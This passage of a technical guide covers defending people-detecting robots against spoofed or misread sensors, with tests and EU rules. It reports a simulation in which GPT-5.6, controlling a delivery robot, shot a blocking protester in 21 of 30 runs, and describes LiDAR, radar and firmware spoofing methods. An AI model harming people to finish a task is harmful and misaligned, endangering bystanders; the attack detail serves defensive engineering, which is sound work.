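The robot's reaction to being blocked can be worse than the delay. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), AI models controlled a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. In one scene, a protester blocked the warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery, while Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. Few delivery robots carry guns, but many are heavy enough to hurt somebody by pushing. The route-planning software therefore shouldn't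 be able to override the separation distance, however long someone stands in the way.

When a person blocks a robot, it can reasonably wait, try another route and call a member of staff. Staff can see who is blocking it and ask them to leave, a risk that the owner of a hidden transmitter doesn't take.

### Genuine data that software misreads

Perception software can also falsely report a person when nobody is attempting deception. A coat on a hook may have the outline of a worker, and a glass door may reflect someone standing elsewhere. The sensor signs an accurate image and attestation confirms that the approved software is running, but that software misinterprets the image.

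Even a fairly accurate detector can make many such errors over a shift. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a learned monitor for robot arms that detected 94 of 100 hazards and raised 10 false alarms in 200 safe cases, a false alarm rate of 5%. Each case covered about one second of movement. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 180 false alarms an hour in ordinary work. The test cases concerned hazards in handling objects and may not resemble ordinary work, so the hourly figure is only an illustration.

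General AI models have similar difficulties. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tested vision-language models as safety guards on 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's point of view. The models missed some hazards and could be fooled by misleading visual cues. The benchmark also includes harmless activities that look alarming, because a guard that intervenes in all of them would be of little use.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, compared how five Claude models behaved in written scenarios and in the same situations when controlling a simulated robot. In the written scenarios, the models nearly always acted safely. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose scenarios that would expose failures, so these rates don't apply to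 everyday use.

A robot that misreads a scene will often misread it again, and robots with the same software are likely to misread it the same way. Someone who notices that a robot mistakes a certain coat stand for a person can trigger a false detection just by moving the coat stand into its path.

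## Checking a reported person against independent evidence

A valid report of a person may still describe someone who isn't there, and the reading alone can't show whether it does. The robot needs evidence that the attacker doesn't also control. The sensor can test whether the echoes it receives come from signals it sent, software can compare the reported person with the surroundings, and other sensors can check the same spot.

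All of these checks sometimes reject a real person, which is the more dangerous mistake. A check can justify cancelling a stop only if it brings the chance that a real person is present below the earlier threshold of about 1 in 100,000.

### Pausing the sensor's own signal

LiDARs, radars and ultrasonic sensors send out a signal and measure its reflection. A person only reflects this signal, so if the sensor pauses at an unpredictable moment, its echoes should die away, and any signal that continues comes from another transmitter. The test doesn't work for ordinary cameras because they don't send out a signal.

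Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, turned this idea into a method called PyCRA. It multiplies the sensor's normal signal A(t) by a switch u(t) that is either 1 or 0:

emitted signal = u(t) × A(t)

PyCRA turns off the sensor's transmitter at random times. An attacker who notices the pause will stop transmitting too, but their equipment needs a moment to react, so PyCRA detects the attack from the signal that remains.

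The sensor's hardware is also slow. In one example, the attacker's signal disappears after 2 milliseconds, while the sensor's signal takes about 35 milliseconds. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how the sensor's signal should fade, and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. It raises an alarm if the average squared difference is larger than normal noise would explain.

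Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on magnetic sensors of the kind that measure wheel speed for anti-lock brakes. At 10,000 measurements a second, it reliably detected attackers whose equipment took 500 to 700 microseconds to switch off. At 30,000 a second, it could do so when the equipment took only 100 to 200 microseconds. The researchers also surveyed commercial coils and found that any powerful enough for the attack would take much longer than that to switch off.

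If the attacker's signal lingered for 10 to 15 milliseconds, PyCRA could also recover the true wheel speed during the attack in most cases. This would help a robot, because a sensor that only detects interference leaves the robot without a usable reading.

The sensor can slow the attacker further by resuming with a weak signal after each pause. The attacker then has to detect the signal above the background noise before knowing it is safe to transmit again. Halving the signal's strength makes detection take four times as long.

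PyCRA can miss a fast attacker, however, because a digital sensor registers nothing between measurements. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, added PyCRA to a medical drop counter, which uses infrared light to count the drops in an infusion. Their attacking device monitored the counter's light and switched off its own as soon as the counter's began to fade. According to a summary of *Sampling Race*, the device could react in 2.8 microseconds. Even a sensor taking 200,000 measurements a second, a rate that Shoukry and colleagues consider achievable, would have 5 microseconds between measurements, so the false signal would be gone before the next one.

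The attack needed only a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. Sampling more than about 360,000 times a second would expose this device, but not a faster one. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defence against such deception existed at the time. Neither team tested a LiDAR. A LiDAR times light to within nanoseconds, so an attacker who needs 2.8 microseconds to react would probably be too slow, but that doesn't show PyCRA would work on one.

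PyCRA also assumes that the attacker is outside the sensor and that the measured object is genuine. A mannequin passes the test because it reflects the sensor's own signal, as a worker does. Malicious firmware also passes because it has access to the timing of the sensor's pauses. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that earlier research on LiDAR attacks also assumed an outside attacker.

### Making the signal unpredictable

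A sensor can also keep transmitting but vary its signal. In *Who Is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) studied this defence for millimetre-wave radar, the type used in cars, after showing how to deceive such a radar. In a car park, they placed a transmitter 20 m from a stationary self-driving car and made its radar register an obstacle 13 m ahead. Baidu's Apollo software then kept the car stopped when the traffic light in the test scenario turned green. In other scenarios, false obstacles made the software brake hard or change lanes. For safety, a driver carried out the software's decisions, at about 10 mph.

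The defence gives each of the radar's frequency sweeps a random phase or starting frequency. A genuine echo carries the same random value, so the radar can process it normally. The attacker's signal lacks that value, so its energy spreads across many distances instead of forming a peak at one. Sun and colleagues show this effect in the radar's output but report no detection rate and describe no driving tests with the defence switched on.

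Their 98.9% detection rate is for a different method, which looks for statistical traces of the attacker's transmitter. They trained it on 3,000 clean signals and tested it on 3,000 signals recorded under attack, so the rate doesn't measure how often the method would reject a genuine echo, the error that matters most near people.

Keeping fixed settings secret would be a weaker defence. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the radar's settings, but *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023) describes an attack meant to deceive radars without that knowledge, using ordinary radar hardware. The settings therefore have to change faster than an attacker can learn them.

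Random phases and starting frequencies may not stop a fast relay. The transmitter in the car park tests recorded the radar's signal and responded in a later frame. A device that sent each sweep back immediately would copy the random values too, and it could shift the frequency to make the phantom appear closer.

In the earlier example, the radar's frequency rises by 30 MHz every microsecond, so a relay 6 m away returns a signal 1.2 MHz below the frequency that the radar is now transmitting. If the relay raises the signal by 0.9 MHz, a difference of 0.3 MHz remains, and the radar detects a phantom object at 1.5 m. Randomising the steepness of the sweep would make the phantom jump around from sweep to sweep. At 40 MHz per microsecond, for example, the same shift would put it at 2.6 m. Sun and colleagues list steepness among the settings that a radar could randomise, but they didn't use it in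 their experiment.

A buyer can't assume that a radar has any of this. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) notes that randomisation would make the paper's attacks impossible if it worked in practice, but would need additional hardware.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, October 2026) describes a similar defence, a chip for a LiDAR that sends its laser pulses in pairs. The sensor randomly chooses the interval between the two pulses and the ratio of their strengths, and it accepts an echo only if both values match. Distance and dark clothing weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio stays the same. A flood of false pulses that matches the interval by chance will rarely match the ratio as well.

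The researchers used such a flood to erase a pedestrian 40 m away. The sensor lost every point without the check and kept 73% of them with it. The prototype couldn't yet run the check live, so the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied it to the recordings afterwards. They acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require another defence.

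Their experiment was about hiding a person rather than inventing one. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes random pulses as an effective defence against injected points, which agrees with the laser tests described earlier. The damage from jamming is harder to repair. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), a jammed LiDAR produces output close to random noise. A robot can easily detect this, but it still has to stop once its last valid reading is too old.

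### Looking for a shadow

A solid person blocks the LiDAR's beams, so the region behind them should contain no points. An attacker who injects false points replaces only some of the measurements. The remaining beams pass between the false points and hit the floor behind, which a real person would have blocked.

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, developed a program that checks for this. It first calculates how long the shadow should be:

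shadow length = distance to person × person's height / (sensor's height − person's height)

If the sensor is 2.5 m above the floor and a person 1.7 m tall stands 3 m away, the shadow is about 6.4 m long. If the sensor is lower than the person's head, the shadow extends to the next wall. The program examines a 0.2 m high layer above the floor within the shadow and scores the points it finds there. Points near the person or the middle of the shadow count most, because stray measurements are more common at the edges. If the total score is too high, the program flags the object as a possible fake.

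Hau and colleagues added fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists to 600 recorded road scenes, 5 to 8 m in front of the vehicle. The program flagged 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real objects. On average, it took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object.

These rates are good enough to raise an alarm but not to cancel a stop. In the earlier example with 999 false reports for every true one, a flag from the program lowers the chance that the person is real from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 14,000. That is still seven times the threshold, so the robot should stop.

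Matching shadows to people may also be harder in factories than on roads. When Hau and colleagues inspected 120 scenes by hand, they could identify shadows for only 41 of 45 pedestrians. They explain that when one object is directly behind another, it can be impossible to tell which object a shadow belongs to. This could happen much more often in factories, where workers often stand next to a machine or bench.

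Shadow-Catcher's designers assumed that an attacker could inject at most 200 points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports reaching this limit with a laser and one older LiDAR model. In the road recordings that Hau and colleagues used, a real pedestrian 5 to 10 m away produces 455 points on average, so a fake one made of 200 points at that distance would have many gaps.

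Attackers have since become more capable. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes equipment that can inject thousands of points, and Sato and colleagues injected at least 1,000 at 60 km/h. If an attacker can replace every beam that a real person would block, the false shadow matches a real one, and Hau and colleagues accept that no defence would be viable in that case.

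A safety laser scanner is easier to fool in this respect because it measures only one row of points. A person 0.5 m wide and 1.5 m away covers about 19° of that row. If the scanner measures every 0.5°, the attacker needs to fake only 38 points, which leaves no beams to measure what is behind the false person.

### Point density and movement

Real objects have more points when they are close, so the number of points on an object can also help show whether it is real. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, trained a neural network to use this relationship. Their program divides the scene into columns 1 m wide and 1 m deep, and the network estimates whether the points in each column look like part of a real object. If too few of an object's columns pass, the program deletes the detection.

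In most tests, the program removed at least 70% of the false cars, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30%. The researchers also tried it with Apollo in a driving simulator. Without the defence, the attack succeeded in 54% of attempts, and the car braked sharply for no reason in 2 of 15 runs. With the defence, both fell to zero, and processing took about 9 milliseconds longer. When an attacker knew exactly how the defence worked, up to 22% of the false cars got through with one of the three detectors tested.

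All these false objects were cars, and the method may work less well for people. A car covers several columns, so the program can take a vote among them, but a person may fit into one. Xiao and colleagues also assumed a limit of 200 points. The false figure that Hallyburton and Pajic created in a LiDAR's firmware had a natural density, so a density check would find little evidence that it was false.

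Xiao and colleagues also tested Shadow-Catcher. The strictest of three settings reduced a car detector's average precision, which falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones, from 72.3% to 50.6% on unaltered scenes. More lenient settings lowered it much less, but Xiao and colleagues' own method was better at removing false cars. Hau and colleagues, who had recommended the strict setting, had tested it with correctly marked objects rather than a detector's imperfect output, which may partly explain the difference in results.

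Xiao and colleagues argue that a car can tolerate an occasional wrongly deleted object because its software tracks objects over time. At 30 frames a second, the tracker in a common camera system accepts a new object after detecting it in 6 consecutive frames (0.2 seconds) and drops it after 60 frames without a match (2 seconds).

The argument is weaker for a robot near people. A worker who steps out from behind a cabinet has no track yet, so deleting their first detections delays the stop. Dropping tracks slowly also helps an attacker who wants to halt the robot. After establishing a phantom person for 0.2 seconds, the attacker may need only one matching frame every 2 seconds to keep it in place.

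Movement can still help show whether a reported figure is a person. Even a person running at 3 m/s covers only 15 cm between scans 50 milliseconds apart, so a figure that jumps 2 m between scans, or appears in the middle of an empty hall, probably isn't a person. But an attacker can make a phantom walk in from a doorway, and a real person can emerge from a blind spot. Waiting for six camera frames before braking would also bring the person and the example robot 0.52 m closer together. As with signatures, the robot should therefore start braking immediately and check while it slows.

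### Two sensors that agree on a phantom

A camera can expose a LiDAR phantom if it has a clear view of the same place and detects nobody there. The attacker then has to deceive both sensors. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan investigated what would happen if an attacker succeeded.

The researchers took recorded road scenes, pasted a picture of a pedestrian into the camera image and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. They placed the false pedestrian 20 to 40 m ahead and ran a detector on the combined data. The detector reported a pedestrian at the intended place in 166 of 200 scenes (83%), with an average confidence of 0.56. With false cars, the attack succeeded in 176 of 200 scenes.

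Khan and Hasan propose using an infrared projector against the camera and a laser or radio transmitter against the LiDAR, but they did not carry out a physical attack. Both devices would have to put the phantom in the same place within tens of milliseconds. The attacker would also need to know how the two sensors are aligned and correct the aim as the vehicle moves. Khan and Hasan assume in their figures that all of this has worked.

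The experiment also did not test the detector with only one false input. The detector, PointPillars, normally works from LiDAR points, but Khan and Hasan used a version that adds camera data to them. Without a test of the false point cluster alone, the results don't show how much the matching picture contributed, so the 83% is weak evidence about how well cameras and LiDARs check each other.

A designer can make the comparison more informative by having each sensor's software look for people separately, then comparing the results. In the system that Khan and Hasan tested, a single detector received the merged data, so there was no second result to compare. Separate detectors would not stop an attacker who can deceive both sensors, but they would prevent strong evidence from one sensor from masking the other's evidence.

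Most attackers wouldn't need synchronised transmitters, because a mannequin appears in the camera image and the LiDAR data at the same place and time, and the two readings stay aligned when the robot moves.

Comparing sensors also gives attackers a new opportunity. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second. If an attacker delays the camera's frames by that long, the camera and the LiDAR report the worker in different places, and poorly designed software might discard both reports as inconsistent. The verifier therefore has to check that the readings were taken at the same time before the software compares them.

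### Voting among three sensors

With three sensors, a robot can take a vote. Suppose each sensor misses a person on 1% of occasions, independently of the others. The designer has to decide how many sensors must report a person before the robot stops:

| Rule for stopping | Chance of missing a person | Sensors needed to invent a person | Chance of missing a person if one sensor is silenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
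| Any of three | 0.0001% | One | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | Two | 1.99% |
| All three | 2.97% | Three | 100% |

Under the any-of-three rule, the robot misses a person only if all three sensors do, and 0.01³ is one in a million. Under the two-of-three rule, it misses a person if at least two sensors do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

If an attacker silences one sensor, both of the others must detect the person, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Although the check was meant to make attacks harder, the robot is then almost 67 times as likely to miss someone as when all three sensors are working.

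Each time a person approaches, the two-of-three rule is 0.0297 percentage points more likely to miss them than the any-of-three rule. At €5 million per missed person, that costs €1,485 on average, about as much as 30 needless stops at €50 each. In normal operation, any-of-three is therefore cheaper unless the robot makes more than 30 needless stops for each real person.

An attack can change which rule costs less. If one compromised sensor sends 999 false reports for every true one, the two-of-three rule avoids almost €50,000 worth of needless stops for each real person. Without evidence from other sensors, the robot had to stop for all 1,000 reports. But if the attacker also silences a second sensor, the 1.99% chance of missing a person has an expected cost of €99,500, and stopping for every report becomes the better choice again.

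A robot that detects a silent sensor can avoid this problem by stopping when either of the remaining two sensors reports a person, which lowers the chance of missing someone to 0.01%. Signed frames with counters help because they expose missing and altered readings. They don't help if the sensor's own firmware removes people from the data before signing it. The robot then still counts that sensor as working, and its chance of missing a person stays at 1.99%.

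The table also depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose all three miss the person together on an additional 0.1% of occasions, perhaps because a pallet hides the person. Any-of-three then misses 0.10% of people and two-of-three misses 0.13%. The two rules now perform similarly, and both miss far more people than the table suggests. Three identical cameras side by side are likely to share many such failures.

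### Estimating how far to trust each sensor

A simple vote gives every sensor equal weight, even one that has been wrong repeatedly. In 2025, Hallyburton and Pajic proposed continuously estimating how trustworthy each sensor is. Their system compares sensors' reports where their views overlap, updates a probability distribution for each sensor's trustworthiness, and gives more trusted sensors more weight when combining the data. They evaluated it in a driving simulator.

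A simpler formula illustrates the principle:

trust = (agreements + 1) / (comparisons + 2)

A new sensor starts with a trust of 0.5. After agreeing with the others 998 times in a row, it reaches 0.999. If it then reports one phantom, its trust falls only to 0.998. This is a serious weakness against the firmware attack described earlier, because the sensor can build an excellent record before anyone activates the code. At 20 comparisons a second, it would have to disagree with the others for about 50 seconds before its trust fell to 0.5.

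Giving recent comparisons more weight would expose a compromised sensor sooner, but it would also make an uncompromised sensor easier to discredit. An attacker who controls two of three sensors can make their readings agree, so that the third appears to be at fault.

When trust in a sensor falls, a robot near people should therefore stop relying on that sensor's reports of a clear path. It should still brake when the sensor reports a person, because no other sensor may have detected them. The trust estimate is more useful for deciding which sensor a technician should inspect than for deciding which reported person the robot should ignore.

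### When the robot may overrule a report

Suppose the front scanner reports a person 1.5 m away, and two other sensors report a clear path. The robot can consider overruling the scanner only if the other sensors could have detected a person at that spot. A camera blocked by a pillar provides no evidence, and neither does a sensor whose field of view passes above someone crouching. The software needs a map of each sensor's coverage and must update it when something like a parked trolley blocks the camera.

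Readings that contradict the scanner must also be recent, have valid tags, and come from sensors that have passed attestation. Otherwise, an attacker could hide a real person by forging two readings that show no one there. The scanner's own report does not have to meet these requirements.

The sensors should use different physical principles. A camera and a LiDAR both depend on light, so fog can impair both. Fog affects radar less, and a pressure-sensitive floor responds to weight. A projected image puts no weight on the floor, and a light mannequin puts much less on it than an adult would. The floor can't distinguish a heavy decoy from a person, but the robot should stop for either.

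The safety rating matters because a component that can cancel a stop can be as dangerous as one that fails to trigger it. If the scanner's stop function requires PL d, the sensors and software that can overrule it should meet at least that level. An ordinary camera can trigger additional stops, but it shouldn't be able to cancel one triggered by a safety-rated scanner. PL d isn't sufficient by itself, because it doesn't measure how often a working sensor fails to recognise a person.

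That detection rate has to be very high. Suppose a worker is within reach 1% of the time, and the scanner reports a person in 1 of every 1,000 empty scenes. If the other two sensors each miss 1% of people, independently, then when the scanner reports a person and both of them read clear, there is still about a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is there. This is 100 times the threshold of 1 in 100,000. To meet it, each of the two sensors could miss no more than 0.1% of people.

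The calculation changes if technicians have confirmed that an attack makes the scanner report a person in every scan, whether or not anyone is there. Its reports then contain no information. If the two sensors with 1% miss rates give independent readings and both detect no one, the chance that a person is there falls to about one in a million. The robot could reasonably continue with those two sensors, provided they are allowed to protect people without the scanner, but it would have to stop if either reported someone.

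In most robots, one of these conditions will be missing, so the robot should stay stopped. The other readings can still help staff restart it sooner. If the alarm shows that the scanner reports a person but the camera and floor sensor do not, staff can check the spot in person and then look for a transmitter, a decoy or a dirty lens.

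## Testing the system and showing that it meets the standards

An assessor tests the design by causing each fault and recording what the robot does. The tests must use the actual robot with its final software and settings, because a delay or a missing check may not show up when each component runs alone.

### The test plan

The plan first tests faults on the data link, then the verifier and the sensor, and finally the scene. Each fault on the link needs at least two runs, one with frames that show a person and one with frames that show a clear path, because the robot should respond differently in each case.

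| Test | What the assessor does | Expected response | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered frame | Changes 1.5 m to 5 m in a frame, then 5 m to 1.5 m, and leaves the tag as it was | Brakes if the frame shows a person, discards it if it shows a clear path, raises a security alarm | The robot treats the false 5 m as free space, or no alarm appears |
| Replayed frame | Records a clear scan and sends it again while a dummy stands in the zone | Rejects the repeated counter and gains no extra time to move | The robot keeps moving because of the old scan |
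| Wrong key | Tags frames with the key of another sensor of the same model | The same as for an altered frame | The robot accepts any sensor from that manufacturer |
| Late frame | Delays every frame by 0.3 s, then delays each frame by 1 ms more than the last | Logs the delay, brakes for a person, otherwise subtracts the distance that may have closed | The robot treats old frames as current |
| Lost verifier | Ends the verifier program, cuts its power, then floods it with forged frames | Brakes at once for a person, otherwise stops when the last valid reading is too old | The robot works on without checks, or a stop command has to wait for the verifier |
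| Swapped sensor | Exchanges the front and rear scanners, then fits one that nobody has enrolled | Refuses to start and names the affected position | The robot starts |
| Changed firmware or calibration | Installs an outdated signed version, then adds 1.7 m to one sector of the calibration table | Attestation rejects the sensor, and the log records the change | The robot accepts the sensor because its signature is valid |
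| Physical decoy | Puts a mannequin in the protected zone, then a life-size photograph | Stops without an authentication alarm, and can resume once the decoy has gone | The robot ignores the mannequin |
| Real person during each fault | Moves a body-shaped target towards the robot during every test above | Stops before contact | Contact, or a smaller final gap than the designer calculated |

The altered-frame test can include every bit in the small fields. If the identity, counter, time and hashes take up 40 bytes, the assessor can flip one bit per frame and test all 320 bits in 16 seconds at 20 frames a second. If the verifier accepts an altered frame, the tag doesn't cover the flipped bit. The wrong-key test should include a session key from before the last restart.

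The designer's own calculation gives the right answer for late frames. The assessor should test a case on each side of the limit, such as 5 m and 2 m of free space in the running example. The assessor should test the growing delay separately because the frames arrive almost regularly. The verifier should raise an alarm well before they are a full second late.

When the verifier fails, the assessor should also press the emergency stop and then restore the verifier with the target standing beside the robot. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires that a lost or restored network connection not start a machine unexpectedly, and that protective devices remain fully effective or give a stop command. It allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stop only if this creates no hazard.

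The calibration test needs one run in which the calibration is changed while the robot is switched off and another in which it is changed while the robot is moving, when start-up attestation can no longer detect the change. In the second run, the sensor should reject the change or the robot should stop.

The robot is expected to stop for a decoy because it has to stop for motionless figures, although this looks like a failure. The assessor should record how long staff need to find the cause of the stop. Tests with lasers or radio transmitters need a specialist laboratory, and a buyer can ask the sensor's manufacturer for the results.

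The last test uses a target on a motorised sled instead of a volunteer because it is meant to provoke dangerous failures. The target has to resemble a person to the sensor, so a radar needs one that reflects radio waves as a body does. If the sled moves at 1.6 m/s and the example robot at 1.0 m/s, about 0.20 m should remain between them when the robot has stopped, which is the allowance for reach and measurement error in the separation distance of 1.77 m. A much smaller gap suggests that the designer left out a delay.

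The sled should set off at different moments, including just before the last valid reading expires and during an automatic restart. A robot with a swapped sensor should not move at all, so it can't hit the target. Those runs are still worth doing, but counting them as successful stops would make the result look better than it is.

### What to record

The assessor measures the added delay by timing the whole chain with the checks on and then off, for instance with the flashing lamp that Bricher and Müller used. The assessor uses the longest delay rather than the average.

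In each trial, the robot has missed a person if it touches the target or doesn't stop for it. The assessor should report these misses separately for each fault, with the number of trials, because an average over all faults could hide one that often causes misses.

Needless stops need a rate per operating hour and a cause for each stop, such as a failed tag, a detector error or a decoy. Recovery time runs from the end of the fault until the robot is working again. Together they give the cost of the protection:

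lost time per hour = needless stops per hour × recovery time

The earlier example of about one falsely rejected frame in a 16-hour day gives 0.07 needless stops per hour. If each one takes five minutes to clear, the robot loses about 22 seconds of work per hour.

A short acceptance test gives little information about events as rare as needless stops. If a robot makes none in 100 hours, the assessor can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.03 per hour, or about one every two 16-hour days. The operator should therefore keep counting needless stops during the first months of use.

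### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

Suppose the robot stops in time in all 3,000 trials with the moving target. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A robot that fails in more than 0.1% of trials has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. With one failure in 3,000, the bound rises to about 0.16%. If the designer then repairs the fault, the count has to start again, because the repaired robot is a different system.

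The 0.1% bound applies to the mixture of conditions in the test. If the assessor runs 500 trials for each of six faults, the bound for any single fault is weaker, at about 0.6%. The trials also have to vary, because 3,000 runs with the same target, lighting and approach mostly repeat a single trial.

In the previous section's example, two sensors each needed a miss rate of 0.1% before they could together overrule a scanner. Demonstrating that rate takes 100 hours at two minutes per trial. Demonstrating a bound of 0.001% would take 300,000 trials, or more than a year of continuous testing.

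None of these bounds applies to attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose conditions at random. Suppose the robot fails only when a person approaches from one specific angle while frames arrive late by a specific amount, and this combination occurs in 0.01% of random trials. A test of 3,000 trials has a 74% chance of never including it. An attacker who discovers the combination can recreate it every time, so the failure rate during an attack is 100%.

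Directed searches find more failures than random ones, as Bao and colleagues showed with their attacks on safety filters. CENELEC's December 2025 draft of EN 50742, a standard on protecting machines against tampering, states that nobody can predict the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability.

The assessor therefore also needs evidence from independent testers, who should get the design documents, a spare sensor and a fixed number of days to break the system. Their report should list what they knew, what access they had and what they tried. If they find nothing, the result shows what level of effort the system withstood, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

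### What the rules require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements that apply only as far as cybersecurity affects safety. The manufacturer has to consider whether someone with unauthorised access to the robot could create a hazard, and the integrator has to do the same for the finished cell. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

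The Machinery Regulation is law and will apply from 20 January 2027. According to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, several trade associations had asked to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to match the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which applies fully from 11 December 2027. The Commission had not decided by late 2025. The consolidated text of May 2026 includes no amendment after 2024, and *Webinar*, an announcement by the Swedish research institute RISE, still gives the January date.

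Two sections of the Regulation's Annex III matter most here. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, has several requirements that correspond to tests in the plan:

- Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance, and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. The same protection extends to hardware that transmits signals or data relevant to accessing that software.
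- The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running.
- It must collect evidence of interventions in that hardware and in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

Attestation can supply the software versions, and the log of failed checks can supply some of the evidence. The log should also record any authorised recalibration by a technician.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires a log of interventions and safety software versions, which must cover the five years after each upload. This log should be stored separately from rejected frames, so that a flood of forged frames can't overwrite it. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must also enable recording of data on safety-related decisions,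 with each record kept for one year.

Both sections concern hazards, not lost production. The European Union's rules may still permit a fixed arm that an attacker can halt at will, if it stops without hurting anyone. The rules are stricter for a humanoid that could fall when it stops, or a gripper that could drop its load, because section 1.2.1 forbids any moving part or held piece to fall.

The Commission is also preparing a legally non-binding guide to the Regulation. In *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) expected it by January 2027 at the latest. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Machinery Expert Group approved the chapter on corruption on 5 November 2026. The Commission released the chapter as a temporary, partial publication, so its wording may still change.

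### EN 50742 and physical deception

EN 50742 is meant to give manufacturers a recognised way to satisfy section 1.1.9 and the related parts of section 1.2.1. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the final draft was with the national standards bodies for a vote on 5 October 2026. An assessor should check the outcome before citing the standard. Even after publication, the standard gives a legal presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

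The draft offers Approach A, for machine builders who don't fully apply the IEC 62443 series, and Approach B, which uses that series. Under Approach A, the manufacturer rates how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker would have to be and how much time they would have. These ratings give each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL), from SRSL0 for completely isolated networks to SRSL3 for cases where an attack is highly probable or almost certain. The same scanner cable could therefore need a higher level on a delivery robot in a public corridor than on an arm in a locked hall.

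The logging rules require that people be able to read the logs and that the machine's documentation explain how to access and interpret them. If the manufacturer uses a binary format, it must describe the format well enough for someone else to write a converter. Where digital recording isn't reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal is enough.

One requirement may conflict with the design described earlier. As IBF Solutions summarise it, the machine must go into a safe state as soon as it detects an irregularity in the integrity of its safety data. A robot that uses its last valid reading when it receives one bad frame doesn't stop immediately. The designer can argue that the robot remains safe during that interval because the calculation assumes that a person is always approaching. Whether an assessor accepts this will depend on the requirement's final wording.

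The standard probably doesn't cover physical deception. CENELEC's December 2025 draft covers software, data, and hardware that can transmit signals or data, where these could affect safety. Its introduction describes attackers who exploit vulnerabilities by communicating with the machine. Deceiving a sensor with a mannequin or a laser pulse doesn't change the hardware, software or stored data, and neither the scope nor the introduction mentions such attacks. The draft also has an annex of threats and mitigations, which an assessor should check in the published version.

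EN 50742 could leave a gap, because the Regulation covers foreseeable malicious attempts without an exception for those that use light or radio waves. CENELEC also notes that the standard does not cover the safety of control systems in general. A manufacturer whose sensors work in public places should therefore assess physical deception separately, even if the robot meets EN 50742.

### How close existing humanoids are

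In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) assessed three humanoids against 39 attacks and 35 defences collected from 89 studies. Digit, a warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, scored 79.5%. Unitree's G1 EDU scored 48.9%, and SoftBank's Pepper, which talks to customers and visitors, scored 39.9%.

The score is a weighted average. Each attack has a severity, which is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. Each defence has an effectiveness e against that attack, which combines how well the defence works in principle with how fully the robot implements it. The robot's coverage of one attack is

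coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e₃₅)

The final score averages the coverage of all applicable attacks, giving severe attacks more weight.

The formula treats the defences as independent, which can make a robot look much safer than it is. Ten defences that each stop 25% of attempts give a combined coverage of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. If all ten depend on the same key, an attacker who steals it may defeat them all. The margins of error, 3 to 4 percentage points, come from varying the inputs by up to 25% in 1,000 simulations. They don't include errors caused by the assumption of independence.

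Surve and colleagues scored the robots from public datasheets and documentation, not by attacking them. A robot could therefore score too low if its manufacturer publishes little about its security, or too high if an advertised feature is poorly implemented. They also warn against ranking robots with very different abilities against each other, because a simple robot may score well only because it lacks the parts that attackers target.

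On the impact scale, a brief disruption rates 0.2 and a danger to people 0.8, so an attack that only halts the robot has a quarter of the weight of an equally likely attack that endangers people. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a robot resists false reports that a person is present.

The individual weaknesses are more informative than the totals. Pepper is vulnerable to replay attacks and denial of service, and the G1 EDU to unauthorised use of its programming interface. An assessor could expect Pepper to have trouble with the replayed-frame test, but would have to run the test to find out. The scores predate the Machinery Regulation's start date and don't measure compliance with it.

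### A model claim

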